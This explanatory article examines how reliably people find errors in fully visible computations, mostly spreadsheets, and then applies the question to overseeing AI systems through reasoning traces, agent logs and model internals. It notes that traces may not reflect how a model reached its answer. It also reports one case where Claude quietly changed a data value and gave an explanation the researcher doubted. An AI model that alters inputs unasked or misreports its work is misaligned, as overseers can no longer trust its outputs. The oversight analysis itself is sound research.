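# How reliably people can audit fully visible computation at scale

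## What it means to audit a computation that is fully visible

In an audit of a computation, people check in an organised way whether the computation is right. The computation is fully visible if an inspector can look at every step, as with a spreadsheet whose formulas are displayed or a program whose source code is open. Since the early 1990s, researchers have given people faulty spreadsheets and counted the errors they find, and software engineers have studied how people read code for even longer. The question of how reliably people find errors now also applies to AI systems, because their developers hope to oversee them partly by reading the text the systems write while reasoning and the logs of what they do.

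### A spreadsheet with three errors in it

Raymond Panko and Ralph Sprague devised the Wall task to study spreadsheet errors. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili, 2026) reprints it with a correct solution. In shortened form, the task is to prepare a contractor's bid for a brick wall, with lava rock offered as an alternative. The wall takes 240 cubic feet of material. Brick costs $2 a cubic foot and lava rock costs $3. Two people will work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, and benefits add 20% to wages. The bid adds a profit of 30% to the expected cost.

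Here is a ten-cell sheet for the brick wall, with three errors planted in it.

| Cell | Label | Content | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Wall volume (cubic feet) | 240 | 240 |
| B2 | Hours worked, whole crew | 48 | 48 |
| B3 | Hourly wage ($) | 10 | 10 |
| B4 | Lava rock price ($ per cubic foot) | 3 | 3 |
| B5 | Brick price ($ per cubic foot) | 2 | 2 |
| B6 | Profit, as a share of cost | 0.3 | 0.3 |
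| B7 | Labour cost ($) | =B2*B3 | 480 |
| B8 | Brick cost ($) | =B1*B4 | 720 |
| B9 | Total cost ($) | =B7+B8 | 1,200 |
| B10 | Bid price ($) | =B9/(1-B6) | 1,714.29 |

The correct bid is $1,372.80, so this one is about a quarter too high. Every formula is in plain view.

The brick cost in B8 uses B4, which is the price of lava rock. To find this error, a reader needs only to follow the reference up the column and read the labels. The error in B10, the bid price, is harder to find because the reader has to know how a markup on cost differs from a margin on price. The label in B6 defines profit as a share of cost, but dividing the cost by 0.7 makes the profit 30% of the *price*, or about 43% of the cost. B10 would be right in a firm that quotes its profit as a share of price. The bid also omits $96 of benefits, which appear nowhere in the spreadsheet. B7 correctly calculates wages by multiplying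 hours by wage. An experienced contractor might wonder about benefits, but only someone with the instructions could know that they belong in the bid and at what rate.

If a reader corrects only B8, the bid drops to $1,371.43. That is within $1.37 of the correct figure, because the errors from the missing benefits and the wrong profit formula nearly cancel. Anyone who compared the two figures to the nearest ten dollars would pass the sheet. But if the profit rate is changed to 10%, the sheet gives $1,066.67 instead of the correct $1,161.60.

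*The Wall and The Ball* (Irons, 2008) describes an error in a finance textbook that prints a forecast income statement with all its formulas. The tax formula multiplies profit by the tax rate and reverses the sign, which works when there is a profit. But the forecast shows a $5 loss in its second year, and the formulas then have the firm receiving $2 in tax and $2 in dividends from its own shareholders. The tax line is arguable, since some tax systems let a firm claim a loss back against earlier tax, but the dividend line is wrong. The error survived into the second edition. Readers had sent corrections to the book's website, including mistyped entries and wrong cell references, but none mentioned this error. Irons suspects a gap in accounting knowledge, though oversight would also explain it.

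### Inspecting, testing and sampling

People use "auditing" for three different ways of checking a computation, which Aurigemma and Panko (2010) distinguish in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*: inspection, testing and sampling. Inspection means reading the computation step by step to find all its errors. For the wall sheet, this means checking each of the ten cells against its label and the instructions. Testing means entering inputs with known answers and comparing the results. Sampling is what accountants usually mean by an audit. An auditor might check 20 of a firm's 400 bid sheets to form an opinion of how well the firm prepares its bids. That opinion may be sound even if there are errors in the other 380 sheets. Aurigemma and Panko point out that much published work on spreadsheet "auditing" was really inspection.

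Testing lets people check a spreadsheet without reading its formulas, but they need right answers to compare its results with. Software engineers call a source of right answers an oracle, and for a complex spreadsheet the only way to get one may be to build a second spreadsheet. The second builder is about as likely to make mistakes as the first. If the two spreadsheets disagree, at least one is wrong, and somebody has to read both to find out which. If they agree, both may still be wrong, because both builders may have misread the instructions in the same way. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Trying every combination of low, middle and high values for the wall sheet's six inputs takes 729 tests.

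Grossman and colleagues call this the problem of confidence. People mostly build a model because nobody has modelled the problem before, so test cases usually do not exist. Trivial tests, such as setting every input to 0 or to 1, catch some errors but do not establish that a model is accurate. In the wall sheet, setting every input to 0 gives a bid of 0, and nothing looks wrong. Setting every input to 1 makes the profit formula divide by zero, which is an obvious error, but it also gives lava rock and brick the same price, so the wrong reference in B8 has no effect.

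Checking is easy when a known good answer exists. In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) had Anthropic's AI model, Claude, build spreadsheets for five business problems, including the Wall task. Many people had already built spreadsheets for these problems, so Grossman and Hsu had a model of each that they were confident was correct. They compared its outputs with those of Claude's model, using both the original inputs and changed ones. The more capable versions of Claude built correct models within minutes. In the largest problem, however, Claude had altered one of about a hundred data values, which changed the best solution in the sixth significant digit. When asked why, Claude gave a reason about numerical stability that Grossman, who knows the field, did not believe. The error was too small to matter to a business,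 but it is hard to see how anyone would have noticed it without the trusted model.

Grossman and Hsu also distinguish verification, which checks whether the spreadsheet carries out the intended model, from validation, which checks whether that model suits the business situation. The reference to lava rock fails verification. If the contractor had forgotten to mention benefits in the instructions, a spreadsheet that omitted benefits would pass verification but still produce a bad bid.

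### Kinds of error

The planted errors follow a scheme that Panko and Richard Halverson published in 1996 and many later studies adopted. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) restates it. Mechanical errors are slips in typing or pointing, such as the one in B8. Logic errors come from choosing the wrong method or writing a formula that carries out the right method incorrectly, as in B10. Omission errors are things wrongly left out of the model, such as the benefits. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that mistyped numbers, a kind of mechanical error, have been quite rare in experiments.

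All of these are quantitative errors, which make a result wrong now, while a qualitative error causes a wrong result later. If the builder had typed 0.3 into the bid formula instead of referring to B6, the bid would be the same today, but it would be wrong after somebody changed B6 because it would not update.

Aurigemma and Panko distinguish planning errors, in which the builder has the wrong idea of what belongs in the cell before typing anything, from execution errors, in which the idea is right but the entry is wrong. A builder who meant to click on the brick price but clicked on the row above made an execution error. One who typed exactly what they intended, but believed that a 30% profit means dividing by 0.7, made a planning error.

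An execution error tends to leave a mismatch within the spreadsheet, such as a label that disagrees with a reference or a formula that differs from its neighbours in the row. After a planning error, the formulas may all agree with one another because the builder applied the wrong idea consistently. The mismatch is then with something outside the spreadsheet, such as the instructions, a contract or the tax rules. If the builder left something out, there may be no cell to inspect. Panko concludes that people who look only at the spreadsheet will probably miss many of its errors, perhaps most, and that they need the requirements and the design as well. Planning errors may also be the more common kind. In 44 income statements that students had built from a written description, Aurigemma and Panko classed 84% of the errors as planning errors.

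That figure is somewhat uncertain because nobody watched the errors happen. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) notes that an auditor who finds a wrong formula can rarely tell whether the cause was sloppy typing, ignorance of the business, ignorance of Excel or a later user's change. The error in B8 could have been a slip of the mouse, or the spreadsheet's builder could have thought the wall was to be lava rock. Studies also define error types differently. Panko uses "omission" for a requirement left out of the model, while *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* uses it for a formula that is wrong because one of its input cells is blank, which is far easier to spot. No classification is generally accepted, as *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) notes, so comparing counts of "omissions" across studies requires checking what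 each one counted.

Finding an error does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) distinguishes Eureka errors, which are easy to prove once somebody points them out, from Cassandra errors, which are hard to prove even then. Panko and Halverson had watched teams of students build spreadsheets and seen members ignore correct warnings from their teammates. The lava rock price is a Eureka error. The profit formula could easily be a Cassandra error if a colleague is sure that it is the right way to calculate a margin.

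### Counting what a reader finds

The detection rate is the share of errors that an inspector or team finds. A false alarm is a correct step that the inspector marks as wrong. If a reader of the wall sheet marks B8, B9 and B10, the detection rate is two out of three, because the reader missed the benefits error. B9 is a false alarm, since its value is wrong only because it includes the wrong number from B8. Most researchers count an error once, in the cell where it occurs, and leave out the cells that inherit it.

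To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many errors there were, so they usually plant, or "seed", a known number. The three errors in the wall sheet were seeded, and they also show the weakness of the method, because there is only one of each kind and each has a tidy explanation. Aurigemma and Panko, reviewing the experience of software engineers, report that people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define, and may not think of some kinds that arise naturally. Good seeding would need a list of the errors people really make, with how often each occurs and how visible it is.

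Natural errors, which a builder makes unintentionally, avoid that problem, but their total is again generally unknown. Aurigemma and Panko used an exercise with a single right answer, so they could identify every error in the students' spreadsheets independently of the people they then asked to inspect them. Companies' working spreadsheets seldom come with a right answer to check against, so the number of errors found in them is only a minimum.

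### The AI records that people propose to inspect

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text an AI model writes while working towards its answer. It is mostly in ordinary language and can look like worked arithmetic. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) propose reading these traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They call the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommend using it alongside other safety measures. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects traces to become less useful for this purpose as models grow more capable. An important difference from the wall sheet is that Excel computes the bid from the displayed formulas, whereas a model's answer need not depend on the steps it wrote down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct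 answers often come with invalid traces.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, opening pages and sending messages, and an action log is the record of what it did. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes logs that hold an agent's messages, its calls to software tools and the tools' responses, and warns that reconstructing events from a long log can take considerable time and expertise. One evaluation it analysed had generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which models handle text. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 650 hours, without stopping to check anything. Pilditch and colleagues used AI models to label the stages of the work and found little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses, an omission that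 a reader could notice only by knowing what research ought to contain. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe a larger case, in which the evaluation group METR investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR's small team gave much of the reading to AI.

Model internals are a neural network's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and its activations, which are the numbers it produces as it runs on a particular input. Anyone who has the model can print all of these numbers and repeat every multiplication. In that narrow sense the computation is fully visible. But the weights have no labels, and there are no instructions for what their values should be. The nearest equivalent would be the wall sheet with its label column deleted and billions of rows added. An inspector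 would have to work out what a cell was for before checking whether it was right.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) links the three records in a chain that runs from a model's internal computation to its reasoning trace and, for an agent, on to its actions, with limits of its own at each link. For each of these records, as for the wall sheet, the question is how much people will catch if they can read every step. Answering it requires knowing how many errors there were to find as well as how many were found, since nine errors found is a good result out of ten but a poor one out of forty.

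## Estimating how many errors there are to find

Before auditing a computation, an auditor can estimate how many errors it contains from how often people make errors in similar work. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, collected error rates for program code and spreadsheets. The rates for code come from four large sets of industrial inspections, in which programmers read each other's work line by line. The rate was 1.9 errors per hundred lines across one set of more than 6,000 inspections, 2.0 in the National Software Quality Experiment, 3.2 in 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems, and 3.7 in 2.5 million lines at AT&T. For spreadsheets, Panko averaged 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built a spreadsheet from written instructions and made errors in 3.9% of cells.

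The two kinds of rate are not quite comparable, because the laboratory tasks had known answers that let researchers identify every error. Code inspectors could count only the errors they noticed, so the true error rates for code must be higher than the reported ones.

The 3.9% is also an average of very different experiments. For people working alone, *Spreadsheet Errors* lists cell error rates from 1.1% to 21%, and the experiment with the highest rate counted mistakes before people had a chance to correct them. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, compare this with typing, where a typist may get 5% to 10% of keystrokes wrong and still produce a document with far fewer than 1% of its characters wrong.

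The lowest error rate for people working alone comes from the Wall task. Seventeen MBA students with plenty of spreadsheet experience made errors in 1.1% of cells, and 24% of their spreadsheets were wrong. Among 102 undergraduates, the figures were 2.2% and 35%, not a statistically significant difference. Panko and Sprague designed the task to be simple and require almost no specialist knowledge, so most real work should produce more errors. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, cite two software studies in which difficult programs had at least twice the error rate of simple ones.

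According to multipliers that Panko reprints from general research on human error, moderately high stress also raises the error rate in work involving diagnosis and decisions, to five times its normal level for experienced people and ten times for novices. Experience never changes a multiplier by more than a factor of two. The multipliers are at best a rough guide for spreadsheets, but they suggest that an auditor should ask how rushed the builder was before asking how senior the builder was.

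### From single steps to the final figure

Suppose that a final figure depends on *n* steps, each with the same probability *e* of containing an error. Suppose also that the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that every step is right is then (1 − *e*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. If any single error makes the final figure wrong, this is also the probability that the figure is wrong.

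| Error rate per step | Chance of a wrong final figure, 25 steps | Chance of a wrong final figure, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% |

The formula roughly fits the laboratory results. Most of the spreadsheets in the experiments that *Spreadsheet Errors* lists had 25 to 50 cells, and 51% of them contained an error. At a 2% error rate, the formula gives a 40% chance of at least one error in 25 cells and a 64% chance in 50.

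The independence assumption is doubtful. A builder who believes that a 30% profit means dividing by 0.7 will make that error wherever a profit appears, and a tired builder may make several errors in an afternoon. The average number of errors is still *n* × *e*, or two for 100 steps at 2%, but clustering leaves more of the work free of errors than the formula predicts. In a workbook at the telephone company NYNEX, a three-person team led by Hicks found 45 errors, all in five of the workbook's 19 modules. The other 14 modules were clean, compared with only about two if the errors had fallen at random across modules of equal size.

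The formula also assumes that every error affects the final figure and that no two errors cancel each other out, although two of the errors in the wall sheet nearly did.

Copying changes the calculation more than anything else. *Correctness is not enough* (Pryor, 2008) applies the calculation to unique formulas, meaning those written afresh rather than copied. Suppose a spreadsheet has 100 formula cells, but its builder wrote only ten formulas and copied each across ten columns. The builder had ten chances to write a wrong formula, so at a 2% error rate the probability of at least one error is 18%, compared with 87% for 100 separate formulas. However, if one of the ten is wrong, the error fills ten cells. Panko adds that people make errors while copying, especially when the references in a formula change in complicated ways from cell to cell. The effective number of steps is therefore between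 the number of unique formulas and the number of cells, and usually much nearer the first.

Pryor found it hard to test the formula's predictions on real spreadsheets because most have neither a specification nor a layout that an auditor can follow.

### What auditors have found in working spreadsheets

Several groups have nevertheless inspected spreadsheets that organisations were using. Panko combines six sets of inspections, most of them by commercial auditing firms that spent several days on each spreadsheet. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the 85 spreadsheets. The table adds details from Panko and Ordway and from Powell and colleagues on which spreadsheets the auditors looked at and what they counted.

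| Inspection | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | Which spreadsheets | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 1 | 100% | A capital-budgeting workbook of 3,856 cells | Any error |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | More than 150 rows each | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | Financial models | Errors that could affect decisions |
| Lukasik | 2 | 100% | Models of 2,270 and 7,027 cells | Differences from a rebuilt model |
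| Butler | 7 | 86% | Submitted with UK tax returns | Errors that required more tax |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 100% | The most financially significant models that one firm audited in a year | Issues raised on a first draft |

None of these was a random sample of spreadsheets. The auditors mostly saw large models that were important enough to pay to have audited. This could bias the result either way, since people may take more care over an important model, but a large one has more places for errors. The published figures also vary somewhat. *Investigating the use of Software Agents to Reduce The Risk* (2008) gives the share for the KPMG models as 95%.

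The finding that 94% of large spreadsheets contain errors also doesn't show whether an auditor should expect two errors or two hundred, because large spreadsheets will nearly always contain at least one even if their builders are very careful. The models that Lawrence and Lee studied averaged 2,182 unique formulas. If one formula in a thousand had an error, and errors were independent, 89% of models that size would contain at least one. At one in a hundred, practically all of them would.

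The average cell error rate would be more useful, and Panko's earlier summaries put it at 5.2%. Powell and colleagues traced that figure to its sources and found that 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind it were Lawrence and Lee's. The 6.9% recorded for those models is the share of unique formulas about which the auditors raised an "issue" with the developers. Lawrence and Lee did not say how many issues turned out to be errors, and the developers later revised each model an average of six times. Averaging the other 13 spreadsheets in the same way gives about 1.3%. The share of spreadsheets with errors hardly changes without Lawrence and Lee's models, since 50 of the remaining 55 in the table, or 91%, had at least one.

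Other collections give lower shares. *Spreadsheet Errors* reports errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but 273 of those came from one set of small-business tax audits, in which auditors counted only errors large enough to require more tax. Panko also thinks the older audits used methods likely to miss most errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) counts nine studies since 1995 that together found errors in 84% of 163 spreadsheets.

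### Twenty-five workbooks and the people who built them

Most of these audits did not establish whether the suspicious formulas were really wrong, or whether correcting them would have changed anything important. Powell, Lawson and Baker set out to answer both questions in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*. They recruited a large financial services firm, a manufacturer, a college and two consulting companies. At each one, five volunteers supplied a workbook they had built themselves. The researchers asked for workbooks from the past year that had 250 to 10,000 formulas and that their builders understood well. Many of those they received were larger, and one had 135 worksheets.

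Each builder first completed a survey about the workbook's purpose and design. Two researchers then audited it independently, reading every unique formula and most of the copied ones, and pooled their lists of suspicious cells. They took each issue back to the builder and classified it as an error, a poor practice or no error, counting the same mistake in several cells as one error. They then corrected each error and recorded how much the most important affected cell changed.

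The audits raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. Nine of the 25 workbooks had none. Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but the right cell happened to hold the same value. The other 70 changed at least one number, and they were spread over 11 workbooks. (The paper's text misprints the total as 177 in one place, but its table adds up to 117. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, repeats the 177 and gives 79 errors with an effect, above a copy of the table that shows 117 and 70.)

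The errors' effects varied widely. Of the 66 errors, out of 70, for which a percentage change was meaningful, 47 changed a result by less than 10% and four by more than 100%. In dollar terms, 24 errors had an effect of less than $10,000 each, while the largest had an effect of $110.5 million. These figures depend heavily on judgement. Many workbooks calculated hundreds or thousands of numbers that fed into nothing else, so the researchers had to decide which cell mattered most. They also measured each error separately, so the figures don't show whether the errors in a workbook added up or cancelled out.

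Two workbooks from the college had 44 and 22 errors, more than half of the total, while two others from there had none. If the 117 errors had fallen at random across 25 workbooks of equal size, every workbook would probably have had at least one. Differences in size explain some of this clustering, but the researchers also describe large differences in how well people designed their workbooks, even between offices a few miles apart.

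All five workbooks from one of the consulting companies were free of errors. The researchers describe it as a small firm with highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence, and they call its spreadsheets "works of art". Croll calculates that if a quarter of all spreadsheets are free of errors, five clean ones would occur together by chance about once in a thousand times, and argues that the firm must have had a systematic process for removing errors. Chance looks unlikely, even though Croll picked out the firm after seeing the results. But five volunteered workbooks from one small firm are not independent draws, and nobody reported how the firm checked its work. The result shows that two auditors can check large spreadsheets without finding a confirmed error, which seems almost impossible by the compounding formula at ordinary error rates.

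### How the definition moves the rate

Only 31% of the issues in the 25 workbooks were errors. An audit that counted every issue as an error would have reported about three times as many errors in the same spreadsheets. If the same share of Lawrence and Lee's issues were errors, their 6.9% rate would fall to about 2.1%, close to the lower rates for program code. This is only an illustration, because the two groups of auditors may have had very different standards for what to raise.

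Asking the builder can miss errors, because builders may defend formulas that are wrong, particularly if the error is a Cassandra error and the only specification is in the builder's head. Powell, Lawson and Baker rarely had to explain to a builder why a formula was wrong. This is reassuring about the 117 errors they confirmed, but it is weaker evidence that the issues they dropped were not errors.

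The unit of counting matters just as much, because one audit can support several correct error rates. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) describes an audit of three workbooks from one company, with 78 worksheets in total. The auditors found that 1,832 of the 60,446 cells, or 3.0%, were faulty. Most of these had qualitative errors, which had not yet made any number wrong. Only 241 cells, or 0.4%, had quantitative errors. The 1,832 cells contained only 109 distinct errors, because people had copied the same faulty formulas within and between worksheets. Dividing 109 by all 60,446 cells gives a rate of 0.18%.

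In an audit of 50 workbooks, Powell, Baker and Lawson found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. Much of the difference comes from whether hard-coding (typing a number into a formula instead of referring to a cell) counts as one. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) notes that an error in that audit covered about ten cells on average, so there were about a tenth as many separate mistakes as faulty cells.

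The most useful rate for planning an inspection is the number of distinct mistakes per unique formula, because a reader who checks a formula once and confirms that its copies match has checked them all. Few studies report this rate. Anyone using a published rate has to find out what the researchers counted, whether that included harmless bad habits, and what they divided the count by.

### How much the errors matter

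Experts draw different conclusions from this evidence. Panko calls the research "substantial, compelling, and unanimous" and argues that companies should find the error rates unacceptable. Powell and colleagues agree that no study of actual spreadsheets has shown errors to be rare or inconsequential. But they do not think the published figures support a reliable estimate of how common errors are, and in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* they warn against claims based on "rough averages and casual research". From the 25 workbooks they studied, they offer two hypotheses for others to test: that many errors are harmless and that devastating ones are rare.

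They also suggest this may be because builders watch the results they care about and fix the errors that affect them, so the errors that survive are mostly where nobody is looking. The interviews give this some support. Several builders were unsurprised to hear about an error. Some already knew that the formula "wasn't quite right" but had seen that it gave the right answer, and others said that nobody used the result any more.

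Panko's main reply is that auditors count only what they find. Aurigemma and Panko note that the audit of 50 workbooks averaged 3.25 hours per workbook, which they think was probably too little to do the job well. This objection applies less to the study of 25 workbooks, because two people read each one and the builders explained what it was for. But Powell, Lawson and Baker acknowledge that their audits could not detect a badly formulated problem, and that they had no practical way to check most of the input data. They say errors in formulating the problem may be the most consequential. Their conclusion that devastating errors are rare therefore covers only errors an auditor can recognise in the spreadsheet itself.

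The 47 errors without effect are not necessarily harmless, because the researchers measured the effect only with the inputs in the workbook at the time. A wrong reference that had no effect then will give a wrong answer as soon as somebody changes either the cell it refers to or the cell it should refer to. Such errors therefore matter much more in a workbook that a firm updates every month than in one that nobody will use again.

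Other evidence on serious errors is thin, and the rate depends heavily on the threshold used. Two professional auditors in the UK, who each checked about three dozen spreadsheets a year, told Panko that they had never seen a major spreadsheet without errors, but that only about 5% had extremely serious ones. Coopers & Lybrand found that 91% of its spreadsheets were wrong by at least 5%. The two figures may be compatible, because a 5% error isn't necessarily extremely serious. Panko and Ordway cite software inspections in which 13% to 42% of errors were "major", though definitions varied between studies. In the 25 workbooks, 19 of the 117 errors (16%) changed a number by 10% or more.

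How serious an error is depends on what the spreadsheet is used for, as well as on the error's percentage size. Panko observes in *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research* that a small error can be very damaging in an annual budget, while an error in a model for buying another company would have to be large to stand out from the uncertainty in the inputs. Powell, Lawson and Baker saw no sign that people take more care when more is at stake. One of the best workbooks they audited scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would have done little harm. Some of the most error-prone calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions of dollars.

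Powell and colleagues are right that the averages are poor, but the spread in their data is a reason to worry about any particular workbook. In four of the 25 workbooks, at least one error changed a number by more than 100%, and a workbook's importance did not indicate whether it would be one of the four.

In a workbook with 200 unique formulas, an error rate of 2% implies about four errors, and 5% implies ten. If those errors had the same mix of effects as those in the 25 workbooks, between two and six would currently change a number, and at most one or two would change it by 10% or more. An auditor can use this estimate to plan the work, but it is rough, since a real workbook may contain no errors or, like the worst one from the college, 44.

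## What share of the errors one inspector finds

Panko reports that people found an average of 60% of the errors across nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets. People are much better at getting cells right when they build a spreadsheet than at finding the wrong ones. If a reader has a 60% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, the chance of finding all of them is 13% in a workbook with four errors and 0.6% in one with ten.

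The share of errors one inspector finds has varied between experiments, with results as far apart as 37% and 72%. The difference comes partly from who did the reading, but probably more from which errors the researchers planted.

### Five experiments with planted errors

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students to look for errors in six small spreadsheets. Each spreadsheet had at most two errors, which the researchers considered simple and conspicuous. The volunteers found about 55% of the errors.

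*Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) tested whether people find more errors when they can see the formulas. The participants were 113 MBA students, who checked a one-page spreadsheet containing eight errors. Two groups read it on paper and two on screen, and in each pair one group could look at the formulas while the other had only the resulting numbers. A fifth group had a printout with every formula in small type under its value. Overall, the students found about 50% of the errors. Those using paper found more than those using a screen, but took longer. Students who could look at the formulas did no better than those who had only the numbers. The fifth group's printout did not help people find errors either, although the printout seemed to reduce false alarms.

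The result about formulas suggests that people who can look at every step will not necessarily find more errors because of it. It doesn't show that formulas are useless, because with about 23 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Some errors also show up in the numbers. In the wall sheet, a reader can multiply 240 by 2 and see that the brick cost should be $480 without looking at the formula in B8.

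Panko (1996) points out in *Hitting the Wall* that nobody in either experiment found every error. This is roughly what we would expect by chance, since if a reader has a 50% chance of finding each of eight errors, only one reader in 256 will find them all.

Experienced spreadsheet users also miss many errors. In a 2004 experiment summarised by Aurigemma and Panko, Warren Anderson recruited 65 people who had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years. Anderson extended the one-page spreadsheet from the experiment on formulas, planted 15 errors in it and had people inspect it in a simulated version of Excel. They found 37% of the errors on average, the lowest rate of the five experiments, and again nobody found them all. Anderson planted different errors, some of them very hard to see, so the lower rate doesn't mean that experience makes people worse at inspection. But the result makes it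 difficult to blame the low rates on the use of students, a common complaint about such experiments.

In 2006, Howe and Simkin ran the largest of the five experiments, in which 228 students found 67% of the errors. Bishop and McDaid adapted the same spreadsheet for 13 professionals and 34 second-year accounting and finance students in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008). It had three worksheets, covering payroll, office expenses and a five-year projection, and contained 42 planted errors. Participants had to correct the errors they found, while a plug-in recorded every cell they selected or changed. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%.

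| Experiment | Inspectors | Spreadsheet | Errors planted | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 30 CPAs and 30 MBA students | Six small sheets | Up to 12 | 55% |
| Galletta and colleagues, 1996 | 113 MBA students | One page | 8 | 50% |
| Anderson, 2004 | 65 experienced users | The same page, extended | 15 | 37% |
| Howe and Simkin, 2006 | 228 students | Payroll, expenses and projections | 43 | 67% |
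| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 13 professionals | Nearly the same as Howe and Simkin's | 42 | 72% (corrected) |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 34 students | As for the professionals | 42 | 58% (corrected) |

Participants in these experiments had little to lose by missing an error. Bishop and McDaid's professionals had no time limit and stopped after 28 minutes on average. A commercial auditor may spend days on one spreadsheet, and more effort might well raise the detection rates. But the participants knew the exercise was about finding errors, which gave them a reason to keep looking, whereas someone checking a colleague's budget may expect it to be right.

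The spreadsheets were also small. Bishop and McDaid describe theirs as well structured, and they expect people's behaviour to vary more on larger, real spreadsheets. Tests on one-page sheets don't measure whether a reader's attention would last through thousands of unique formulas, so the rates are probably too high for spreadsheets of that size. Planting errors may have affected the overall rate less than critics feared, since the students in Aurigemma and Panko's study found 56% of natural errors.

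### Which errors people miss

An average detection rate doesn't show the large differences between errors. Anderson's 65 participants all inspected the same spreadsheet, and the share who found a particular error ranged from 2% to 58%.

| Share who found the error | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| 51% to 58% | A variable left out; a wrong range; a sum that took in extra cells; operations in the wrong order; "25" typed for "C25"; an incomplete range; one of two errors with COUNTIF, which counts the cells that meet a condition |
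| 32% to 42% | The wrong cell added; addition in place of multiplication; a typing error in the data |
| 15% to 17% | Values summed that should not have been; a number stored as text |
| 2% to 8% | The other COUNTIF error; an error with VLOOKUP, which looks up a value in a table; a "Y2K" date problem |

Most of the errors in the top row are in formulas that a reader can compare with the labels and cells around them. Several errors lower down look normal. A number stored as text can look like any other number, even though Excel's SUM function ignores it. A mistyped figure may be as plausible as the correct one, and then only someone with the original data can detect the error. An advanced function does not by itself make an error hard to find, since 51% of people found one of the COUNTIF errors and 8% found the other.

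Anderson's low average therefore depends heavily on the choice of errors. Without the five that people found least often, the average would have been 50%, the same as in the experiment on formulas. A researcher could probably get an average of 80% by planting easier errors. Teo and Lee-Partridge (2001), in *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection*, used two spreadsheets that required no specialist knowledge and also found that detection depended on the type of error and how prominent it was.

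Bishop and McDaid's comparison with Howe and Simkin's students suggests that instructions matter too.

| Kind of error | Professionals | Students | Howe and Simkin's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 79% | 63% | 54% |
| Breach of a company rule | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Data entry | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Clerical, such as spelling | 17% | 11% | 66% |

(The last column does not fit the overall rate of 67%. With the numbers of errors that Bishop and McDaid describe, it would average about 60%, so one of the published figures may be wrong.)

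The largest difference is in clerical errors. Howe and Simkin told their students that the spreadsheet might contain spelling mistakes. Bishop and McDaid's participants showed little interest in such mistakes, and most of the professionals thought they were irrelevant. Asking people to look for one kind of error can apparently raise its detection rate a great deal.

Inspectors who look for more kinds of errors may find fewer of some kinds. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment in which Purser and Chadwick surveyed professionals and students twice, giving them a classification of spreadsheet errors the second time. People then identified more qualitative errors, as expected, but fewer quantitative ones. Howe and Simkin's students, who were also looking for spelling mistakes, found fewer of the formula errors than Bishop and McDaid's students did. This may be because they were dividing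 their attention, but the two groups also came from different colleges.

#### Omissions and errors that need outside knowledge

Panko argues that people are least likely to find omissions. *Thinking is Bad* gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for typing and pointing slips, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about 0% for modelling errors, which include omissions and wrong requirements. Anderson's results seem to contradict this, because the error people found most often, at 58%, was one he described as omitting a variable.

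Anderson and Panko are probably describing different kinds of omission. Anderson's description suggests a formula that leaves out one of its terms, which a reader can notice by comparing it with nearby labels. Panko means a requirement that is missing from the model altogether, like the employee benefits in the wall sheet, and noticing it requires checking the spreadsheet against the instructions.

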